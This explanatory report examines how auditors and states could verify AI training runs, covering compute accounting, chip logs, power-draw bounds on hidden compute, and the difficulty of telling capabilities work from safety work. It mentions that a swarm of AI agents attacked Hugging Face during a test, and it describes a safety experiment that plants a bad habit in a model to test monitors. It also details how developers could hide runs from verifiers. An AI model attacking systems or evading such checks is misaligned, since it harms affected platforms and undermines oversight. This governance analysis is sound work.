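# Verifying AI training runs by combining partial measures

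## What a training run is and what checking one involves

A training run is a computation that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an AI model so that the model gets better at some task. The largest runs keep thousands of specialised chips busy for months. Laws, company promises and proposed treaties now depend on facts about these runs, such as how much computation a run used, what data went into it and what it was for. Verification means finding out whether the developer's account of those facts is true. The "developer" (called the "prover" in technical papers) is the company or state whose run is being checked. The "verifier" is whoever checks it, which could be an auditor, a regulator, another company or another state.

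The finished model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from it how many chips worked on it or for how long. Testing the public product gives some evidence, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it misses every model the developer keeps to itself and leaves a model's history unknown. If a model gives dangerous answers, its safeguards may have been weak from the start, or someone may have trained them away later. So the verifier also has to look at the training process: the chips, the power supply, the records, the data and the staff.

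### Chips, compute and the stages of training

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers connect them into clusters, and a data center houses one or more clusters. Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. To convert between the two, engineers need the model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed spent on operations the model requires.

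A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, supplies 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at 40 percent utilization. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 such chips for 29 days. At 30 percent utilization, the same run takes 39 days. A verifier who knows the type and number of chips and the dates of the run, but not the utilization, can only estimate a range for the run's size.

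Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions or more. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights partway through a run. Developers keep checkpoints so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash, and verifiers want them because they record how the run went. Pre-training is the opening stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. All three are forms of training, whereas inference is running a model with fixed weights to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a customer's question. Reinforcement learning includes a good deal of inference, because the model has to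 produce attempts before they can be scored, so training and inference are harder to tell apart from outside than these definitions suggest.

### Rules that would need checking

The rules already in force mostly depend on the size of the training run. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Large developers above that threshold must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

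Lawmakers chose compute partly because it depends on physical hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that frontier models cannot do without compute, large clusters are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues add that electricity is a worse measure because it has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms fit on equipment too small to find. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as chips get faster and more numerous and as algorithms need less calculation for the same result, which means the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year. For that reason, Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" work as whatever thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months, without giving a FLOP figure. With the H100-class chip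 above, 5,000 chips over three months perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the European threshold. With newer chips, the same definition gives a higher number.

Other rules would concern what happens inside a run. An agreement might ban certain training data, such as the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, or require particular tests before a developer trains a model further or deploys it widely. It might also cap the share of compute that goes into capabilities work, meaning research or training that makes models more able, whatever else it achieves. Some proposals would have developers publish that share. Baker and colleagues argue that most such rules pose the same problem for the verifier, who must establish which models, data and code the developer really used and can then run any test on them. That holds better for some rules than for others. A verifier may be able to confirm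 that 90 percent of a frontier model's training data obeys a rule, but confirming it for 100 percent is harder, because a developer can break the rule in the last few percent with very little compute. Methods that measure large amounts of calculation are therefore poorly suited to checking bans on small amounts of dangerous data. A cap on capabilities work also requires the verifier to know the purpose of a run as well as its contents.

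### Why 2026 made the question pressing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. A day later Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The statement did not call for a pause, and its signers disagreed about whether a slowdown would be wise. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google signer thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because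 a plan would be better than a panicked reaction.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities now. His reasons were that AI is playing a growing part in building its successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that proves possible. The law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of the plan lists three things that companies might agree to limit: the amount of training compute, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. These limits differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A verifier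 can add up compute, but needs the developer's code and records to check the structure of a run, and has to know what the work is for to tell whether a system is improving other systems.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* found that it provides for neither a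 common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but none of the four layers includes confirming how large a training run was or what it was for.

By the end of November, there was at least one concrete promise about how a model would be used. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, and Anthropic immediately adopted a small version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this commitment and dismisses it as absurdly little. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed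 Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). An outsider could not check a promise of either length by counting chips, because the same model on the same chips might be repairing a billing system or designing its successor's training.

### Four claims, and why one gap is enough

Verification normally starts from a declaration, the developer's own statement of what it ran, on which chips, with what code and data. The verifier then has to decide whether the declaration is accurate, whether what it describes is allowed, and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues, who adapted a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, split this into four claims:

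1. The declared work really took place as described.
2. The declared work obeys the rule.
3. The known clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden clusters large enough to matter.

If all four are true, no large-scale violation can have happened, but if any is false, such a violation may have happened, however well the verifier has confirmed the others.

Suppose an agreement forbids large runs on pathogen data. A developer declares one cluster of 20,000 chips and one three-month run on a listed data set. If the first claim fails, the verifier finds the listed data clean, but the model was trained on other data. If the second fails, the declaration is honest, but the verifier's test misses forbidden sequences in the listed data. If the third fails, the declared run is genuine and clean but used only half of the cluster's time, and the other half went into an undeclared second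 model. If the fourth fails, the declared cluster is in order, but the forbidden run happened in another building. In each case a large model has been trained on pathogen data, and the check that would have caught it in one case would miss it in the other three.

A developer who means to cheat can choose among these gaps, and will presumably choose the widest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier would catch 95 percent of violations of the first claim, 90 percent of the second and third, and 30 percent of the fourth. A developer who knows these figures will violate the fourth claim, so the whole arrangement detects 30 percent of violations rather than the average of about 76 percent, and raising the 95 to 99 changes nothing. Baker and colleagues treat the detection rate for the weakest claim as only an approximation of the overall rate, for two reasons. The easiest gap to exploit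 may also be the most expensive, as with a secret data center, which could push a cheat towards a riskier route. Or the developer may split a violation, with some unexplained compute in a known cluster and some in a hidden one, each too small to count as large-scale. To guard against splitting, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, for instance setting the threshold for each claim at half the rule's own threshold.

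Some questions don't need all four claims. A developer who wants to show that a particular model came from a particular licensed data set needs only the first two, because this is a positive statement about one run. Showing that something did *not* happen is much harder. "We trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP this year" is a statement about every chip the developer could have used, and so are most promises to slow down.

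### Three levels of trust

The value of a check depends on who is being checked and what they would do to pass. The easiest setting is a cooperative audit, in which the developer wants the verifier to succeed and opens its systems to inspection. The main dangers in this setting are mistakes, sloppy records and overly optimistic reporting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board classes audits by people as checks that require some access and trust. Where both exist, much is already possible. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

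Rival companies have stronger reasons to mislead, and much to lose by letting inspectors in, because the weights, code and data that would prove compliance are also their most valuable secrets. They need a neutral party, or technology that runs an agreed test on secret material and reveals little more than "pass" or "fail". The law firm Holland & Knight also warns that American courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a restriction of output, which antitrust law can forbid outright whatever the motive. Any serious arrangement between companies is therefore likely to involve government, even if they trust one another's figures.

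When hostile states verify each other's training runs, the developer may control the chips, the meters, the building and the livelihoods of everyone who works there. The UN board says this setting requires hardware that detects tampering, joint inspection of hardware and software for hidden back doors, and secure supply chains from the factory to the data center. The most optimistic experts estimate that building verification into the chips themselves would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible. Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful that states could achieve verification under these conditions, but they judged in 2025 that methods based on chips and sensors would probably remain open to circumvention until much more research was done. They also judged that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there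 are and how loyal they stay, and that the value of interviews depends on whether those accomplices can lie undetected.

The value of a usage log, the record of which jobs ran on which chips, depends on whether the developer is cooperative or hostile. Suppose a compliant developer always produces a clean log. In a cooperative audit, a developer who has broken the rule by accident might produce a clean log only one time in ten, so a clean log multiplies the odds of compliance by ten. A hostile state that breaks the rule and writes the log itself will produce a clean one every time, so a clean log leaves the odds unchanged.

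## Why no single measurement shows what a run is for

Even an unfalsified log lists only what ran on the chips, but some rules also depend on what the work was for. People use "purpose" here to mean three things, and a verifier needs different evidence for each.

### Three meanings of "purpose"

The "purpose" of a training run can mean three things. It can mean which calculations the chips performed, starting from which code and data. It can mean what the finished model can do, for example whether it can write and debug a training program without help. It can also mean what the developer wanted when it ordered the run. These do not always match. A company might order a cheap model for answering customers' questions, carry out ordinary pre-training, and end up with a model that is excellent at AI research.

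A verifier can learn about the physical process from chip-hours, power readings and re-run segments, and about the model's abilities from test scores. Project plans, budgets, messages and interviews are the main evidence of intent. Samples of training data give a little evidence about all three. For example, a developer who buys 50,000 exercises in AI research probably wants a model that is good at AI research, and training on them will probably make it good at that. How staff use the finished model is also evidence of intent, but it doesn't prove what the developer intended during the run, because plans change.

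A model's abilities are hard to pin down because they depend on what users connect to it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with authors from Google DeepMind, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which performs much better with tools than without them, after exactly the same training. A tester who leaves out the tools will underestimate the model. Intent is hard to verify because there may be no single intention behind a run. A run on 10,000 chips needs many people's approval, and the researcher who proposed it may want a scientific result while the executive who signed the budget wants a better product.

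### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on any one measurement goes like this:

1. Each measure records one aspect of a run.
2. Runs with different purposes can agree on that aspect.
3. So one measure cannot decide between those purposes.

Most measurements of a training run capture only one aspect of it. A power meter records watts, and a benchmark records correct answers. An interview can cover any aspect of the run, but the verifier has to check the answers against other evidence.

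The second premise is empirical, and some figures published in late 2026 support it. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p* over a test set, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their scores on a capability index that combines many tests. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have losses of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on the index, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training.

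Compute totals have the same weakness. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 at its high setting scored 77 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o with extra training that used less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. A verifier who doesn't know whether utilization was 30 or 40 percent is unsure of a run's size by a third, and could easily miss that extra training. Both comparisons are about ability, and intent is tied even more loosely to any measurement, since a developer can change its plans for a model without changing any number in the file.

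A single measurement can distinguish some purposes, because runs for those purposes would give different results. If a developer claims to have trained a frontier model from scratch with a hundredth of the usual compute, the compute total alone shows that the developer has probably misdescribed the run. A single measurement can therefore often refute a declared purpose, but it can rarely establish one. Even many measurements can't establish the purpose if runs with different purposes would match on everything the verifier can measure.

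### Three runs of equal size

Suppose that three companies each use 10,000 H100-class chips for 29 days, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. The first trains a model to sell. The second trains a model with a deliberately planted bad habit, to find out whether its monitoring tools can detect such habits in a highly capable system. The third wants a model that will speed up its own AI research. A verifier might find something like this (the entries are invented):

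| Evidence | Product model | Safety experiment | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Power readings | a month of heavy load | a month of heavy load | a month of heavy load |
| Training data | web text, code, programming tasks | the same, plus examples that plant the habit | the same, with more tasks on designing experiments |
| Test scores | strong at programming | strong at programming | strong at programming |
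| Plans and interviews | sales forecast, release date | research question, draft paper | list of internal teams waiting for access |
| Later use | customers | laboratory tests | the company's own researchers |

Measuring compute and power doesn't help show what the run is for. The training data could reveal the safety experiment if the verifier's sample includes some of the examples planted to teach the model a bad habit. If they make up one document in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 documents will miss all of them 37 percent of the time. Finding them still doesn't show what will happen to the model after the experiment. Even if the researchers who planned it were sincere, the company will own a highly capable model that it could train out of the bad habit and sell.

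Telling the product model from the research model is harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research, and the engineering includes writing code, which many customers also pay for. The two models can therefore have similar data and scores. They could even be the same file, differing only in who gets access and what those people ask for, and then no examination of the chips, data or weights could separate them. Anthropic also writes that public benchmarks are informative about what AI systems can do, but that only evidence from inside the companies can show how far those systems are speeding up AI development.

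### What counts as capabilities work

A cap on capabilities work requires a way to distinguish that work from everything else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to log and publish how they divide their compute. They define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also benefits safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Because the definition depends on effects, a verifier can apply it without knowing what anyone intended.

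Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording isn't that important as long as a company cannot use its other internal compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. But they count work with "any" positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, while allowing non-capabilities research to have "minimal" effects and requiring internal inference for safety only to avoid "significant" ones. A project that makes models slightly better could therefore be classified either way. Their illustrative company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 4 percent on other research. If it reclassified a capabilities project that used 4 percent of its compute as other research, the safety-friendly share would double to 8 percent, while the capabilities share would fall only to 60 percent.

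Reinforcement learning is the most important hard case because it consists largely of inference, in which the model makes attempts at its tasks, called "rollouts". In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent of the time, with the highest share for long outputs. In their own smaller test, the share was 49 percent, rising to 58 percent when the model reasoned at greater length. Rollouts also run on the same inference engines that developers use to serve customers. A verifier who learns that a cluster spends 80 percent of its time on inference therefore can't conclude that it mostly serves customers.

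Patel (2026), in *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, calls the two workloads very similar and says the big difference is that the model learns from one of them. They also differ physically. For instance, in the usual synchronous setup, a training step has to wait for its slowest rollouts. But such signs show at most that reinforcement learning is happening, not whether the developer is using it to make a model safer, more capable or both. Dean and Larsen count rollouts as internal inference, which they split into capabilities and safety, so calling something inference doesn't exempt it from a cap.

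Developers typically discard rollouts after using them to update the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that what a model learned can be recovered from its rollouts. If so, a developer who keeps old rollouts could use them to teach another model the same skills, and the value of the original computation depends partly on what happens to its outputs.

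**Customer traffic** raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a programming assistant answers a million questions in March, and in June its developer trains a new model on the answers. In March the chips were serving customers, and the computation was no different from any other month's. Dean and Larsen put customer traffic that feeds back into capabilities in a separate "trained on" category, even if the company paraphrases it first. In their example, this category takes up 2 percent of all compute, and the rest of customer service takes up 19 percent. But they also suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, and a company may not decide what to train on until months later. It would then have to correct figures that were accurate when it published them.

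AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies required to devote a minimum share of compute to customers also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. This seems easier to check, because the verifier can look for customer data in the training set instead of classifying each conversation by its eventual use. However, companies would lose a source of data that they may also want for harmless improvements.

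**Safety research that raises capability** poses a different difficulty because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. Training a model to notice its own mistakes could make it both more honest about its work and better at it. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and expects regulators to struggle to distinguish the two, both because companies know more than regulators do and because the distinction is ambiguous. It proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company would then pay for any capability advance alone but share it with competitors, so it would have much less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research.

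A company that must publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less useful for real systems. AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went into capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement worked. Its projections assume that a 25 percent safety share advances capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent used for them directly, which gives a rough estimate of the overlap between safety and capabilities work. Dean and Larsen's "any positive effect" test, read literally, would count the whole 25 percent as capabilities work.

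**Distillation** means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, an early student, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Making such a model takes compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student, but Epoch AI found that policies typically count only the student's training. Training on text generated by another model, a related practice, can also take a lot of compute. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute, but the 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force, did not.

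Distillation can also change what the older run is for. The capable model from the safety experiment could become the teacher for next year's product, even if no one planned it. A verifier who classified the experiment correctly when it finished would then have to decide whether to reclassify it or to count the teacher's compute again under the student.

### A chip that records everything

Someone could object that these difficulties all come from relying on partial measurements, and that chips which recorded everything they ran would remove them. Baker and colleagues say that security features built into chips offer the greatest transparency into how the chips are used, and could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error, although the technology still has serious unsolved problems. Suppose someone solves them, and every chip a developer owns keeps a complete record that nobody can alter.

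That would settle the physical question. The verifier could also recover the weights and test the model as often as it liked, which would settle much of the question about abilities. Chips also run finished models, so if the company's researchers started using the new model to design its successor, the record would contain their requests and the model's answers. This would be very strong evidence of whether Anthropic had kept its 14-day promise about new frontier models. The objection therefore refutes the view that technical evidence can never be evidence of a run's purpose.

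The verifier would still have to interpret what the chips recorded. If a model repairs a program that moves data between servers, the repair might speed up customer service, a training run or both. AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research, and thinks this is doable "with some iteration". That seems plausible for most sessions, though someone would still have to decide what counts and defend that decision in disputed cases.

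Timing is a bigger difficulty. Six months after training, the product model and the research model have very different histories. But a verifier who has to approve a model's use needs an answer on the day training ends, when the two histories may be identical because neither model has been used yet. The chips would also provide only partial evidence of intent, since they would record whatever staff typed into programs running on them but not what executives agreed in a meeting. To learn about plans, a verifier has to ask people and read documents, and to learn about later use, they have to keep monitoring the model after training.

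### The gap between a checkable rule and its aim

Even if a verifier can check a technical rule perfectly, the rule might not achieve its purpose. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether a developer obeyed the rule. A rule such as "trained with fewer than X FLOP" or "scores Y on a benchmark" may not fully capture an aim such as preventing harmful capabilities. A developer could declare everything honestly, obey the rule, and still produce the kind of model the rule was meant to prevent.

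Compute thresholds show why one measurement is not enough. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, so a verifier could measure such a run exactly and correctly report that it fell below the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, which would cover more models today but would also become outdated.

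A limit on pre-training loss would have a different gap. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity (another way of expressing the loss) and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through. Lorica's summary of Anthropic's reply notes that such a limit would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

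Baker and colleagues recommend rules that target harmful development as narrowly as possible. Where precise targeting isn't possible, they recommend cautious thresholds that experts and policymakers review periodically. Others want to regulate the risky activity itself. The think tank IFP, for example, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and moving resources away from them once they pass a threshold. This comes closer to the aim, but the verifier must again sort work by its purpose.

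AI Futures Project goes furthest in this direction. It describes compute shares and capability limits as imperfect proxies for lowering risk. Ideally, it would have outside assessors estimate the risk directly, and the law would limit each company to, for example, 1 percent existential risk per month. It acknowledges that such estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors for favourable ones. Two competent assessors could study the same complete record and estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.5 percent and 2 percent, and the verifier would have no further measurement to settle which is right.

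## Compute accounting for declared and undeclared work

Compute accounting starts with a developer's total chip time, which is based on how many chips it owns and how long they ran. Assessors can agree on both figures. Subtracting the time used for declared work leaves the unexplained remainder. A small remainder rules out a large undeclared run on the known clusters. A large remainder could come from such a run, but also from chips that stood idle or did the declared work inefficiently.

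Baker and colleagues note that "compute accounting" used to mean only estimating how much compute a customer consumed on a particular cluster. A verifier needs two estimates, one of the compute supplied and one of the compute that declared work explains. These should come from different sources, because if the developer provides both, they will match regardless of what happened. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify then or soon after. The amount is easier to verify, because verifying the allocation requires sorting the work as well as counting it.

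### An early design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early scheme for checking training runs through the chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and checkpoints, and would have to show that repeating the training leads to the saved weights. Countries that produce chips would track them through the supply chain, so that nobody could quietly build up a stock and declare only part of it.

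The verifier would then inspect a random sample of chips, looking for saved weights that belong to no permitted run. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips had worked on a forbidden run. If the logs were intact, inspecting 300 chips would identify at least one of these about 95 percent of the time. The verifier therefore needs to inspect only a small share of the chips, but the scheme requires logs that the developer cannot alter and a complete list of chips to sample from. Shavit presented it as a set of open problems and warned that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Later work has looked for ways to account for compute from outside the chip.

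### Three ways to balance the account

The verifier learns about chips, hours and watts from registers and meters, but a declaration is mostly about FLOP. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the two.

The chip-hour method counts the hours for which chips were active and converts the declared work into the same unit:

explained chip-hours = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

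The verifier can count chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's power supply, along with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Baker and colleagues expect that many ways of counting would work, because chip-hours are a coarse measure and the industry already bills by them. Choosing what utilization to assume is harder, because utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineers' skill. The verifier assumes a high figure so that the declared work accounts for fewer chip-hours, which leaves less room to hide undeclared work. It also has to know the chip's true peak speed. A manufacturer from the developer's own country might understate that speed, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with a reference chip or even scanning its circuits layer by layer.

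The operations method estimates from power readings how many operations the chips performed:

total operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

explained operations = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)

HFU, the hardware FLOP utilization, counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones. Repetition is normal in training because recalculating an intermediate result is often faster than fetching it from memory. If the chips perform 1.3 operations for each one the model requires, HFU ÷ MFU is 1.3. A cautious verifier assumes a low ratio, and 1 is the strictest choice. The verifier must also assume that it knows how many operations the chips perform per joule, which depends on the type of arithmetic, the movement of data, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent between day and night.

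The signature method looks for the physical pattern that declared work should produce, such as the rise and fall of power draw or of data traffic:

explained chip-hours = chip-hours in which the measured pattern matches that of verified declared work

The verifier can find out what pattern to expect by running the same work on its own similar hardware, or the developer can derive the pattern from a model of the workload. Either way, the verifier must assume that nobody can produce the right pattern while using fewer chip-hours than declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence for the signature method. Using only the current that the chip drew, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of short recordings of prohibited training, including disguised training.

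A verifier can combine the signature method with either of the others. For example, if a developer finds a way to exceed the assumed utilization, the power pattern may look unfamiliar. The chip-hour and operations methods are harder to combine for training, because the strictest chip-hour method assumes the best possible speed, while the strictest operations method assumes no recalculation, and efficient training usually involves some recalculation.

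All three methods depend on knowing that the declared work happened and that the developer did not count it twice, which re-execution is meant to check. They also need a way to handle non-AI work, since the same chips can run scientific simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other chips, reviewing its code, or designing a separate check for it.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

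Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that runs for 90 days. It supplies 216 million chip-hours. The developer declares one training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. How much of the supply this explains depends on the utilization that the verifier assumes:

| | 40 percent utilization | 50 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per chip-hour | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
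| Chip-hours the declared run explains | 41.7 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of the cluster's supply | 19 percent | 15 percent |
| FLOP that a 5 percent remainder could hold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization but the developer's engineers achieved only 40 percent, the verifier credits the run with 33.3 million chip-hours when it really took 41.7 million. An honest developer then has 8.3 million chip-hours that it can't explain. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the engineers achieved 50 percent, the verifier credits the run with 8.3 million chip-hours that it never used. At 50 percent utilization, those hours are enough for an undeclared run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold.

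The declared run leaves more than 80 percent of the supply for the developer to explain with other work, such as serving customers, smaller experiments and reinforcement learning. The utilization of this work is also uncertain, probably more so, since developers often accept lower utilization to answer customers quickly. If everything on the cluster ran at 40 percent and the verifier assumed 50 percent, a fifth of all chip-hours would remain unexplained, enough for 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slightly more than the declared run.

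How complete an account must be depends on the rule's compute threshold. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, would take 3.2 percent of this cluster's chip-hours, so an account that leaves 5 percent unexplained can't rule it out. The same account can rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, which would take 32 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin of half the rule's threshold, which would lower the tolerable remainder to about 1.6 percent for the European threshold and 16 percent for the Californian one.

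### How tightly power bounds hidden work

Baker and colleagues (2025) thought it might be feasible, for any given type of work, to model the relation between power and operations with small error bars. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how well such a model holds up when the developer wants to mislead the verifier. They assume a perfect meter and a declared workload that really ran, and leave everything else under the developer's control.

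Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden work that the total energy cannot rule out, as a fraction of everything the chip could do in the period at full speed. Hidden work needs both energy and time, so β is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

The term h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The terms r_high and r_low are the most and least energy per operation that this work could have needed, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could need. The term b covers uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it isn't calculating, and γ is how many times faster hidden operations could run than declared ones. As the declared work grows, the energy limit rises because the verifier is less sure how much energy that work should have used. The time limit falls because the chip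 has less time for anything else.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip by running 60 variants of one standard calculation. Energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how many bits the chip used for each number. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 picojoules. A hidden operation needed at least about 0.51 picojoules. The first part of the energy limit is then roughly 2.1 × h, b is about 0.26, and γ is 2.

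The two limits meet when the declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity. At that point β is 1.16, so the readings can't rule out hidden work amounting to 1.16 times what the chip could have done in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. This is the worst case for the verifier, and it is close to the 40 or 50 percent utilization that large training runs commonly achieve.

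That bound may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that all the uncertainties favour the developer at once, and Kimpson and colleagues don't show that any real schedule could achieve this. In their tests with work that was actually hidden, the hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and the energy check detected none of it. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

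A verifier who knows more can do better. In the table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier can rely on | Upper bound on hidden work (β) |
|---|---|
| Power readings and a confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Re-execution of the declared work, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work that needs at least as much energy per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
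| A chip that stayed warm and loaded throughout, so that its background power is less uncertain | 0.059 |

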